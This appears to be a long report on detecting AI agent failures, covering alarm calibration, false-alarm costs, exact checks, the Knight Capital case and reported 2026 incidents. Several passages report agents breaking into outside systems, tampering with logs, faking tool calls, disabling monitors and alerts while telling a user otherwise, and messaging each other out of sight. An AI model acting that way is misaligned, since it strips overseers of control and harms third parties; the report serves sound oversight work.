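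The researchers also split the successful runs at random 200 times to measure false alarms on runs not used for fitting or calibration. CURA's recall was 0.41 at the 10% false-alarm limit. A cumulative sum of token counts alone reached 0.34, and so did an alarm that always went off at step 40. These two simpler alarms had a slight advantage because their false-alarm rates were measured on the runs used to calibrate them. When CURA's rate was measured the same way, it caught 30 of the 71 failures and each of the others caught 24. A difference of six failures is weak evidence for ranking the alarms. CURA's lead was larger at the 20% limit, but at the 5% limit CURA did about as well as the token count.

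#### What happened after the alarm

An early alarm is useful only if someone can act on it. Kumar and colleagues reran 70 of the failed tasks with the looser 20% limit. Whenever the alarm went off, a stronger model, Claude Opus 5, reviewed the task, the plan and the recent steps, then corrected the agent or made it plan again. The alarm went off in 38 of the reruns, and 23 of the 70 tasks succeeded. The same number succeeded when Claude Opus 5 planned all 70 from the start, so the alarm matched that result using the stronger model on about half of the tasks.

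Some of these tasks might have succeeded on a second attempt anyway, and Kumar and colleagues had no control group to check this. Dubey (2026) tested it with a similar monitor in *Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures*. Rolling flagged runs back to an earlier step and resuming from there rescued 45% of the failures, while just retrying rescued 16%.

False alarms also did some damage. CURA flagged 46 of the 290 successful runs, and when the researchers reran those tasks with the same kind of help, eight failed (two of them without any intervention). That reduced the net gain from 23 tasks to 15. Stopping every flagged run would have been much worse. At a false-alarm rate of about 10%, it would have saved 28% of the tokens but cut the share of tasks completed from 80.3% to 72.3%.

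#### What the certificate does not cover

The certificate limits only false alarms. It doesn't guarantee any level of recall or precision, and a run without an alarm may still be wrong or unsafe. In this test, about one run in five failed, and 30 of the 49 alarms at the 10% limit were real. If only 1% of runs failed, the same recall and false-alarm rate would give a precision of about 6%.

It also applies only to runs like those used for calibration. When Kumar and colleagues applied the threshold to runs planned by a stronger model, the false-alarm rate tripled. Dubey calibrated a monitor on one model and used it on another doing the same tasks, and it flagged 75% of the healthy runs. A company would therefore have to recalibrate its alarm whenever the supplier updates the model. An agent trying to avoid detection could also write less and leave out the telltale phrases, so Kumar and colleagues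 advise against ever training an agent against its own monitor.

#### Fast, quiet failures

CURA adds up scores over the course of a run, so its total takes time to reach the threshold of 16.97. To reach it in five steps, the scores would have to average almost 4. CURA mostly catches failures in which the agent struggles for a long time. It caught 61% of the 28 failures in tasks that involved several applications, but only two of nine in the web browser and none of the five in documents and the media player. The numbers for single applications are small, but the pattern is consistent with how a cumulative sum works. Most of the missed runs ended quickly, with little repetition, and the agent then confidently claimed success.

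Dubey found the same weakness in runs that other researchers had collected. Of 771 failed runs, 61% ended within three steps of the point where the failure began. Dubey's monitor caught only 4.8% of the failures when the threshold was set to allow false alarms in 5% of healthy runs.

Longer runs can also fail without visible signs. In one of Kumar and colleagues' document-editing tasks, the agent correctly carried out a plan that assumed the wrong style. The result would have scored 0.29 out of 1. With the right content in the plan, the same agent scored 0.99, and nothing in its behaviour distinguished the two runs. In the invented company, an agent that promptly pays a fraudster would look just as normal, so the check on the payee's account has to work even when the agent's behaviour shows no signs of difficulty.

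### How much of the skill is run length

Failing agents often take longer than successful ones, so a monitor can appear to detect failures well when it has mostly learned to recognise long runs. Naagarajan and Streif (2026), in *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution*, argue that much of the reported performance of failure monitors comes from patterns like this. They studied 660 runs of a customer-service agent built on Llama-3.1-8B, a small model. The agent succeeded in only 64 of those runs.

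| Method | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Distance of the model's internal state from its usual state in successful runs | 0.787 |
| The same, after removing the effect of transcript length | 0.679 |
| Number of steps | 0.716 |
| Search for repeated actions and text | 0.670 |
| Length of the transcript | 0.640 |
| Language-model judge | 0.433 |

The internal-state detector therefore had some skill of its own, but less than its headline score suggests. It also needs access to the model's internal activity, which a company that rents a model over the internet usually doesn't have. CURA's advantage over length is still smaller on finished runs. An eight-signal version scored 0.828, compared with 0.802 for total token count alone, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

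Transcript length can still help detect failures, and an alarm based on it costs almost nothing. But failing runs can be longer than successful ones in one kind of work and shorter in another. On Naagarajan and Streif's airline tasks, failing runs had longer transcripts, and length alone scored 0.740. On the retail tasks, failing runs were slightly shorter, and length scored 0.456. A company should first try a simple length alarm on its own work, and pay for a more elaborate alarm only if it catches more failures at the same false-alarm rate.

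Monitors that name the step where a run went wrong have a similar problem. In three groups of runs, a rule that always named the last step was right 67% to 96% of the time without reading the run. Most of these failures were cases where the agent gave up, and the researchers' labelling convention marked the point of giving up as the decisive step. When the researchers replayed all 596 failures in the main set, only 66 had a step that had put the goal out of reach.

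Naagarajan and Streif also calculated how precise their detector would be if failures were rarer. At a false-alarm rate of 10%, its precision would be 25% if 5% of runs failed and 6% if 1% did. They recommend using such a monitor to rank runs for human review, not to replace that review. If the invented company's clerk had half an hour a day, she could check the ten payments it ranked riskiest, knowing most would be sound.

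#### Exact checks

Checks that recompute a result can raise far fewer false alarms than checks for unusual behaviour. Dubey tested a program that recalculates the total in an agent's answer from the data the agent's tools returned. It caught 60% of the failures and raised no false alarms in 63 sound runs. The statistical monitor caught 54% of the failures, with a false-alarm rate of 17%. Adding a check that the agent had made every required tool call raised the share of failures caught to 96%. These checks work only where software can recompute the answer or list the required steps, but that covers much of what the invented agent does.

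A monitor that raised no false alarms in 63 runs could still have a true false-alarm rate of 4.6%, since at that rate it would have a 5% chance of raising none. To show with the same confidence that the rate is below 0.1%, it would have to pass about 3,000 sound cases without a false alarm. The invented company processes that many payments in just over six days, so it can measure the rate on its own work if somebody checks any alarms. Another of Dubey's checks, which tests whether a tool's reply has a form that the tool can produce, raised no alarms in 1,825 healthy runs. With the same confidence, its rate is below about 0.16%.

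### Stakes, reversibility and the agent's powers

A company shouldn't use one threshold for everything its agents do. Partnership on AI's *Prioritizing Real-Time Failure Detection in AI Agents* (2025) identifies three factors that determine how much monitoring an agent needs. The first is stakes, or how serious a failure could be. Scheduling a meeting is low-stakes, while handling sensitive financial data or changing critical code is high-stakes. The second is reversibility, or how easily someone can undo an action. Examples of irreversible actions include financial transactions, deleting data and sending messages. The third is affordances, or what the agent's design lets it do, such as choosing and combining tools as it goes or keeping a memory between sessions.

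Partnership on AI gives no numbers, but its factors fit the cost formula. Higher stakes raise M, the cost of a miss, while reversibility lowers it because the company can recover part of the loss. The table applies this to invented actions, assuming each needless review costs $20.

| Invented action | Cost of a miss | Review when the risk exceeds |
|---|---|---|
| Writing a draft summary that a manager will read anyway | $50 | 29% |
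| Paying $9,000 when the company could recover two-thirds of it | $3,000 | 0.7% |
| Paying $9,000 when the company could recover nothing | $9,000 | 0.2% |

Giving an agent wider powers can raise both the probability of a failure and its cost. Suppose the invented agent has a permanent memory and stores a fraudster's bank details there. It then pays the fraudster $2,000 every week until someone notices. If that takes four weeks, the first mistake costs $8,000 and the threshold falls from 1% to 0.25%.

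When the possible loss is large enough, the threshold falls below the base rate, and the company should review every case, whatever the monitor's score. If one payment in 1,000 goes wrong, the company should do this once a miss would cost about $20,000. The invented company requires the finance manager to approve any payment above $10,000. On these figures, that rule makes sense if at least one in 500 such payments would otherwise go wrong and the company would lose the full amount each time.

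Partnership on AI warns that monitoring an agent can cost about as much as running it, and that a poorly calibrated system may overwhelm people with alarms or miss critical failures. The cost depends heavily on the method. Dubey's statistical monitor takes less than a millisecond per step, whereas having a second language model judge every step can cost more than running the agent.

### When the check must come before the act

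The formula applies only when a review can still prevent the loss. If the damage is complete before anyone can respond, lowering the threshold on a later check won't help. The deletion in the PocketOS case took about nine seconds, so even an immediate alarm would have reached a person too late. A check has to come before the act if the loss would be serious and nobody could detect it and respond in time to reverse it.

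For payments, an alarm may still be useful after the agent gives the instruction. If the invented bank sends payments out at 16:00 and accepts cancellations until then, an alarm at 15:00 leaves an hour to act. A company can also create more time by holding risky payments for a few hours.

But blocking an action can make a false alarm more expensive. Suppose each needless hold makes a payment late and costs the invented company a $100 penalty on top of the $20 review. F is now $120, and the threshold rises to 120/2,120, or about 5.7%. The alarms from the monitor with a precision of 4.5% were worth a $20 review, but they would no longer justify holding every flagged payment. The company could review held payments quickly enough to avoid the penalty, or hold only the higher-risk flagged ones.

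Checks before an action also can't detect problems that develop while the agent carries it out. Qin, Luan and colleagues (2026), in *Harnessing Embodied Agents*, compared control systems for robots in simulation. Their system blocked 96.2% of unauthorised actions, and other systems that filtered actions beforehand did equally well. Their system also detected 61.3% of problems that arose during an action, while the others detected none. Processing invoices is very different from controlling simulated robots, but it can also go wrong partway through, for example if a supplier's account details change between the check and the payment.

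Srikumar argues in *We Can't Monitor AI Agents at Scale. Here's What It Will Take* that monitoring exists for failures nobody could predict and block. The invented company could therefore hold every payment to a new account until the call log shows the supplier has confirmed it. This check is exact, and the money might be impossible to recover. For payments to established accounts, the company could let the agent proceed and have the clerk review the riskiest ones before the bank's cut-off.

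## Whether automated monitoring can catch every failure

All the monitors described so far miss some failures, but many of their faults look repairable, so a good enough monitor might seem able to catch everything. The argument that it could has four premises:

1. Every failure leaves a record.
2. The monitor can read that record and trust it.
3. Somebody wrote down beforehand what counts as a failure.
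4. Somebody acts on the alarm in time.

If a failure meets all four conditions and the monitor compares the record with the standard correctly, the organisation will catch the failure early enough to act. Work by METR suggests that these are the right conditions to check. The Indian Express reports that METR described a simple monitor in which one AI system reviews each action that another proposes and refers harmful ones to a person. METR found that an action might fall outside the monitor's criteria, never reach the monitor, evade detection, or reach a human reviewer who wrongly clears it.

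Each of the four premises is true of many failures, but none is true of all of them. Suppose each is true of 95% of the invented company's failures. If the exceptions are independent, all four premises are true of 0.95⁴, or about 81%, of failures, and the company misses nearly one in five. If the same failures are exceptions to all four premises, it misses only 5%.

### What gets recorded

The argument for the first premise is that agents act through software, which can record whatever passes through it. Traces record the agent's steps, and many also include the time of each step and the model's written reasoning. Reviewers can use these records to answer questions that nobody thought to ask at the time. OpenAI found the Medicare access weeks later, in a review that Information Age describes as covering "billions of agent evaluation and training runs".

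Article 12 of the EU's 2024 AI Act will require high-risk AI systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must help people identify when a system may present a risk, and help its supplier and users monitor it. For systems that identify people at a distance, for example by their faces, the logs must at least record certain details, such as when each use starts and ends. Suppliers and the organisations that use the systems must keep the logs they control for at least six months.

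Under the Omnibus, the amending law that the National Law Review described, these duties will apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses on the Act's high-risk list, such as hiring and credit scoring. They will apply from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that EU safety law already regulates. Paying invoices isn't on the list, so the Act would not require the invented company to keep these logs.

Six months can also be too short a time to keep logs. According to Mint, a review in September 2026 identified an incident from January involving Anthropic's models. A company that deleted its logs after six months would no longer have had any from the time of the incident.

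Automated monitoring can miss failures because many relevant facts never enter the software. Nobody logs a telephone call by default, and a customer who gives up waiting may leave no complaint. Companies also remove information on purpose. According to *Kullanıcıların ChatGPT'ye yüklediği fotoğraflar ortalığa saçıldı*, a report in the Turkish newspaper Sözcü, OpenAI's agents took 53 images that users had uploaded to ChatGPT and posted them on outside hosting sites. OpenAI had sensibly anonymised the images before using them in training, but this meant it could not trace them to the original accounts or notify the users individually.

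An organisation can add missing records, for example by logging its calls or keeping the link between an image and an account in a separate, locked database, but somebody has to notice each gap first. Fuller logs also contain more personal data and take longer to search, so a recorded failure can go unnoticed for a long time. IANS's *OpenAI alerts over 100 organisations of AI agent incidents* (2026) reports that OpenAI's review covers about 50 petabytes (50 million gigabytes) and could take months. The Indian Express puts the reported cost at more than $500,000 a day.

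### Records the agent can change

A record is more trustworthy if the agent can't alter it, so Paul Cragg, writing in ITPro, advises companies to store their logs out of the agent's reach. The Hugging Face investigation offers some support for this premise. OpenAI said the agents targeted automated systems used to evaluate their performance, but that this did not ultimately affect the records those systems reviewed (Satter, 2026, *OpenAI Report Says Its Network Was Hacked*). OpenAI also reported "little evidence of attempts to thwart human reviewers", but did not answer when Satter's news agency, Reuters, asked whether that meant there had been some attempts.

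However, agents do interfere with their records. Chetan Arora told The Indian Express that the same investigation found roughly one in five of the agents had tried to tamper with their activity records. That figure is second-hand, and some of the attempts may have failed. It is also higher than the roughly 7% of transcripts in which METR found clear evidence of faked tool calls, though the two figures may count different things. Even 7% is too high for a monitor that relies on the agent's own account as evidence.

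An agent may also weaken its monitor during routine work. OpenAI discovered on 6 October that an agent moving a program to a new version had removed its connection to the monitoring system to make the program match a reference copy. ABC Audio's *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026) reports that the agent had considered whether to keep the connection but took its coding instructions as permission to drop it, then told the user that it had not removed the monitor. OpenAI says it has no "satisfying explanation" yet and is developing tests of whether its models tend to evade monitoring.

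Similarly, an engineer at the invented company might ask an agent to speed up the payment program, and the agent might delete a slow step that copies each payment to the monitor. A daily test payment would reveal the missing step within a day, but only if the person who checks the result doesn't rely on the agent to run the test.

Monitoring can miss a failure that was accurately recorded if the record belongs to someone else. Fortune (2026) reported on 9 September that researchers had found traces of OpenAI's agents in a publicly visible log at Vanderbilt University and on a chemistry wiki built by a high school teacher. OpenAI's own monitors would not normally check either place. Arora says that good tools for following agents across two companies don't exist yet. Contracts could require the companies to share their logs, but this wouldn't cover sites like the teacher's wiki, whose owner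 has no contract with the company running the agent.

### Monitors with the same blind spots

A monitor that reads a complete and accurate record can still miss a mistake if it would have made the same one. In *When Passing Tests Hides Vulnerabilities*, Bai, Waseem and colleagues (2026) tested seven agent systems that write or repair security-sensitive code on 150 programming tasks. All seven used the same model, GPT-4o-mini. Some had a single agent, while others divided roles such as programmer and reviewer among several.

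Bai and colleagues looked for silent failures, which they defined as code that ran and passed the available tests but still contained a security weakness. In one case, the agent was supposed to stop a program from running unsafe commands. It added a check on the length of the input but left the unsafe command in place. The tests used only harmless inputs, so the code passed. A scanning program and a scoring formula based on known dangerous patterns flagged suspicious code, and a researcher reviewed every flagged case. The researchers confirmed 170 silent failures in 1,030 valid runs, or about 17%. In nearly half of these failures, the agent had left out a security measure the code needed.

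The AI reviewers stopped none of the 170, and different systems often produced similar insecure solutions. Bai and colleagues suggest that the shared model may be one reason. The study doesn't measure how often AI reviewers miss such weaknesses, because code that a reviewer had corrected would not have counted as a failure. GPT-4o-mini is also an old model, and newer ones probably write safer code.

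An organisation can use a monitor that works differently from the agent. In this study, the program that flagged the suspicious code searched for fixed patterns and used no language model. It would still have missed a weakness with no known pattern. For payments, the bank ledger is an even better check, because the bank keeps it for its own purposes and does not depend on the agent's understanding of what happened.

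### Failures nobody foresaw

A monitor needs a standard, and people can only write rules about things they have thought of. The best answer is a closed list, in which the organisation states what the agent may do and treats everything else as a breach. If the agent's task had come with a list of public sources it could use, any attempt to open other files would have raised an alarm, even if nobody at OpenAI had foreseen an intrusion into a Medicare website.

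A closed list would cause a false alarm each time an agent took a useful step that wasn't on it, and companies use agents partly because they can find such steps. If one in 50 of the hypothetical agent's invoices needed an unlisted step, the company would have about ten extra alarms a day.

A closed list also covers what an agent does better than why it does it. Arora names four kinds of behaviour that current monitors are likely to miss: slow, persistent attempts that never look dramatic; coordination visible only across a group of agents; an agent's edits to its own logs; and the use of an authorised tool for an unintended purpose. No list of permitted tools would catch the last kind, because the tool itself is authorised.

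Arora's example of coordination is the Hugging Face intrusion, in which he says no agent looked suspicious individually. That is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's own account, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), which quotes the reasoning of an agent that described itself as attacking a third party, "potentially outside intended scope". A monitor that read one agent at a time could have flagged that reasoning, although it might not have shown how many agents were involved.

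A case from the same summer better illustrates a failure that fitted no existing category. Fortune (2026) reported on 7 September that OpenAI's agents had been writing messages to one another on DseWiki, a German wiki, and that its moderators began deleting the pages in June. The researchers who made the episode public believe OpenAI's staff probably learned of it earlier, because the activity stopped abruptly after people or organisations linked to OpenAI visited the wiki.

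OpenAI's later statement, in Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident*, helps explain the silence. The company had mostly treated misalignment, meaning behaviour that conflicts with what people intended, as a research question to discuss in publications. It handled the Hugging Face intrusion under its ordinary procedure for security incidents. The wiki messages fit neither category, and OpenAI said it was "past time" to define standards for when and how to share such incidents.

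Organisations usually write a rule after a failure, which helps with the next failure of the same kind. But companies keep giving agents new tools and tasks, so there will always be failures that no rule covers yet.

### Authority nobody wrote down

Standards can be vague, and they can also be incomplete because people often grant authority without writing it down. Suppose the invented agent's written grant covers only invoices that match a purchase order. For eight months, the agent has also paid a courier's bills of about $40, which never have purchase orders. The finance manager has received a monthly list of these payments and has never objected.

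A human clerk might reasonably conclude that the manager approved, because people can signal approval by not objecting. But the manager may never have read the lists. A monitor that follows the written grant will flag every courier payment, while one that learns from past practice will accept them all, along with any long-standing mistake that nobody noticed. Neither can establish whether the agent had authority, because that depends on facts about the manager that aren't in the data.

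The monitor can still help by raising one alarm so that she can decide. Her decision gives the company a rule for future payments. For past payments, the company has only her recollection, which she may slant if one of them has since become embarrassing. This is a reasonable way to put unwritten authority in writing gradually, but people then set the standard after some of the acts it applies to.

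### Knight Capital's 97 warnings

Even when a failure leaves a trustworthy record and everybody would agree it was a failure, somebody still has to act. Knight Capital, an American stockbroking firm, lost more than $460 million through a software fault on 1 August 2012, although its own systems had been sending warnings since early that morning, according to *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), an order by the US Securities and Exchange Commission. Knight settled the case without admitting or denying the findings. Its system was conventional software, not an AI agent, but its staff, like anyone who receives an alarm, still had to act on the warnings.

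Knight had written new code for the program that sent customers' orders to the market. A technician copied it to seven of the eight servers but missed the eighth, and nobody checked the work. That server still contained old code, called Power Peg, that Knight had stopped using in 2003. The setting that turned on the new code on the other seven servers turned on Power Peg on the eighth. Power Peg had counted completed trades and stopped when it had filled a customer's order. In 2005, Knight had moved the counting function elsewhere without retesting Power Peg, which no longer stopped when an order was filled.

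Orders for early trading began to trigger error messages at about 8:01. By the time the market opened at 9:30, an internal system at Knight had sent a group of staff 97 emails that named the order program and the error "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed these emails as alerts, and staff generally did not read them.

While processing 212 customer orders after the opening, the faulty server sent millions of orders to the market and made some 4 million trades in 154 stocks in about 45 minutes. Senior staff saw a large unwanted position building at the opening, but their monitoring screen generated no automatic alerts, did not display the limits that applied, and became slow and inaccurate when trading was heavy. The account that held the position had a $2 million limit, but no automatic control enforced it.

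Knight also had no procedures to guide staff in such an incident. The technology team looked for the fault while the program kept trading. In one attempted fix, they removed the new code from the seven servers that were working properly, which made the problem worse by activating Power Peg on those servers too.

The SEC concluded that Knight could have prevented the event by including the emails in its monitoring. It also noted that Knight had no control that compared the orders leaving the program with those entering it. Knight agreed to pay $12 million (SEC, 2013). On the SEC's reading, Knight's monitoring was badly designed, and the case is little evidence of what a good system could do.

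That is largely right, but it relies on hindsight, because someone would have had to realise before 1 August that an obscure message about discontinued code was important. Knight also had an earlier chance to improve its controls. In October 2011, one of its trading desks mistakenly used test data to produce live price quotes, and the firm lost nearly $7.5 million. According to the SEC, Knight made changes to prevent that exact problem but did not consider more broadly whether its controls could stop erroneous orders.

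An automatic stop would have worked without anyone understanding the fault. Knight already had automatic shutdowns for some strategies in one trading group, and a similar limit on the whole firm's position could have ended the episode much sooner. For the most severe alerts, OpenAI now expects staff to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false, and it aims eventually to have fully automatic shutdowns for severe problems.

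Thirty minutes would have been too long for Knight, whose losses would have passed $300 million by then if they had built up evenly. The hypothetical agent would make 30 payments in that time, which the company might still be able to cancel. An automatic stop is faster, but every false alarm interrupts the work, so it makes sense mainly where losses can grow quickly.

### Alarms that people saw

Nobody at Knight read the warnings, but OpenAI's staff did read one before the Hugging Face intrusion. On 27 June, a security tool flagged suspicious activity, which staff traced to agents using an improvised message board to move through the company's network. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the on-call staff decided the test did not need to stop. Two weeks later, the agents broke into Hugging Face's servers.

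OpenAI says that an internal team had seen an agent using the message board in late May, and had also seen agents go online without permission. When the agents' activity caused an outage in early July, the leaders who handled it did not know about the board or understand why the agents' communication mattered. Clearing the affected system accidentally wiped the board, but the agents built another after the tests resumed. Several people in the company had part of the evidence, but nobody with the power to stop the tests had put it together.

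An agent can also stop a monitor's alerts from reaching the people who rely on them. On 3 October, an OpenAI agent working on a repair disabled automatic alerts to the security team. It had earlier been told not to send messages during a search, and it took this as a reason to suppress the alerts. Denar's *AI агентите ја презедоа контролата*, a Macedonian report based on CNBC's coverage, adds that the monitor kept recording throughout.

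### Reviewers who can't object

Many organisations answer doubts about automated monitoring by adding a human reviewer. Kasneci and Kasneci (2026), in *The Safety Failures We Are Not Instrumenting*, argue that this often produces "fictional human oversight", in which a person formally approves each decision but lacks the time, expertise, evidence, authority or incentives to judge it independently. Their paper is a perspective based on other people's research and does not estimate how common the problem is.

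A shortage of time is the easiest kind to calculate. Suppose 24 of the invented company's 480 daily payments are above $10,000 and need the finance manager's approval. Checking each one properly takes three minutes, or 72 minutes in total. If she has half an hour, she can spend 75 seconds on each payment, or check ten properly and approve the other 14 unread.

It is harder to detect automatically whether a reviewer has the evidence and authority to reject an agent's action. A manager approving a payment may receive only the agent's summary, without the supplier's original invoice. Or she may have the invoice but know that her director will complain whenever she holds up a payment. The log will record her approval the same way whether she checked the payment or clicked without looking.

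Kasneci and Kasneci recommend measuring whether review works, for example by the time spent on each case, the share of decisions that reviewers overturn, and the share of deliberately planted errors they detect. They warn that a low rate of overturned decisions is ambiguous, because either the agent or the reviewer could be responsible. Planted errors help to separate the two explanations. If the company gave the manager 20 flawed requests over three months and she rejected eight, her recall would be 40%. With only 20 tests, the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from about 20% to 60%, but the company would know that her signature was not a reliable check. (It would also have to make sure that none of the planted payments went out.)

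Hiring more reviewers, showing them the original documents and protecting those who object would help with this problem. A defender of full monitoring might therefore say that the problem lies in staffing, not monitoring. But these measures cost money every day, and the failures they prevent are mostly invisible, so the organisation may well cut them after a quiet year.

### How long detection took in 2026

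Incidents that AI companies disclosed in 2026 give some idea of how long failures can go undetected. Most of the dates come from the companies themselves, and those for the Medicare case come from Information Age's timeline. Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (July 2026) reported that the tests involved in Anthropic's first three incidents dated back to April. The Indian Express reports, without giving dates, that Google has also admitted that its agents tried to access websites in ways beyond their remit.

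| Incident | Date | Date of discovery | Who discovered it | Detection lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medicare portal, as known to OpenAI | 19 June (Australian time) | By 12 August | OpenAI, in a review of old runs | Up to 54 days |
| Medicare portal, as known to the agency that runs it | 19 June | 11 September | The agency's staff, from an email OpenAI had sent | 84 days |
| Hugging Face intrusion, as known to Hugging Face | From 11 July | Unknown; public on 16 July | Hugging Face, before OpenAI contacted it | Up to 5 days |
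| Hugging Face intrusion, as known to OpenAI | From 11 July | Alert on 19 July, linked to Hugging Face on 20 July | OpenAI, after a security alert about its own network | 9 days |
| Anthropic's first three test incidents | From April | Unknown; public on 30 July | Unknown | Up to 4 months for the earliest |
| Anthropic's fourth incident | January | September | A review of past activity | About 8 months |
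| Google's incident | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |
| Messages on DseWiki | By June | Moderators were deleting pages in June | The wiki's moderators; outside researchers later made it public | Unknown |
| Security alerts disabled at OpenAI | 3 October | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |
| Monitor removed at OpenAI | Unknown | 6 October | Unknown | Unknown |

The Medicare case has two lags because OpenAI could stop its agents, but only the agency could repair the portal. OpenAI sent its warning about a month after its discovery. ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’* reports that the company attributed the delay to "validating and investigating the facts". The warning went to an inbox for tips from the public, where nobody saw it for almost 36 hours. The news took nine days to reach the prime minister's office. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian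 government health portal* (2026) reports that the Australian government also wants to know why its own systems did not detect the access.

The length of a lag also depends on which event is counted as the start of the failure. For the Hugging Face intrusion, the table starts on 11 July, when the agents first ran commands on Hugging Face's servers. But according to OpenAI's timeline, the agents gained unauthorised internet access on 26 May, 54 days before the alert of 19 July. If the team that noticed such access in late May had the power to act, the lag was only a few days. But the people who stopped the tests didn't know what that team had seen, so 54 days is closer to the truth.

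OpenAI claims that its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. At the time, its monitors that read agents' written reasoning did not run on these tests. The claim is plausible, but it is weak evidence of how well monitors detect new failures, because OpenAI used what it had learned from the investigation to improve its monitor's ability to find the kinds of behaviour that had occurred before applying it in the retrospective review. Outside scrutiny was also limited. According to Fortune's September report, OpenAI set the terms of the review by METR and Redwood Research, which covered roughly the week of the breach and excluded a separate compromise of OpenAI's own infrastructure.

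### What the dates leave out

A table like this can include only failures that somebody has found. It makes detection look faster than it is, because the failures that take longest to find are still missing from it. In an invented example, ten failures begin on the first of every month for a year, starting in January. People find five of each ten after one month and the other five after ten months, so the true average lag is 5.5 months. By 1 January of the following year, people have found all 60 quick cases but only 15 of the 60 slow ones, those from January, February and March. The 75 known cases have an average lag of 2.8 months, about half the true figure, and 45 failures remain undiscovered.

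The number of known incidents has also been growing as people search. OpenAI's figure of more than 100 notified organisations covers only notifications sent by 26 September, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI's rogue AI problem grows as more than 100 organizations receive warnings* (2026), and the review was still going on. On 16 November, California's attorney general sued OpenAI over the safety of its tests. According to the business magazine Inc. Russia, the case materials mention at least 80 incidents, most of them not previously public. OpenAI denies systematically neglecting safety. These figures measure different things, so they don't give a rate, but they suggest that the incidents in the table are a small part of the total.

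The table is also of limited relevance to ordinary business functions, because only the two October cases, in which agents weakened monitoring during routine programming, closely resemble everyday office work. The agents in the Medicare, Hugging Face and Anthropic cases were in companies' internal tests, and in the Hugging Face case OpenAI had deliberately reduced the safeguards. OpenAI later found that adding the instructions and surrounding software of its public product could make agents more than 100 times less likely to compromise infrastructure in the same kind of test. A company that uses the public product should therefore see such intrusions much less often, but it will probably have fewer security staff than OpenAI to notice one.

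Unpaid invoices and missed telephone checks don't usually make the news either, so there is almost no public information about how long companies take to find them. The invented company could measure its own delay by withholding a few test invoices from the agent, without telling the staff who watch the monitor, and timing how long it takes someone to ask where the payments are.
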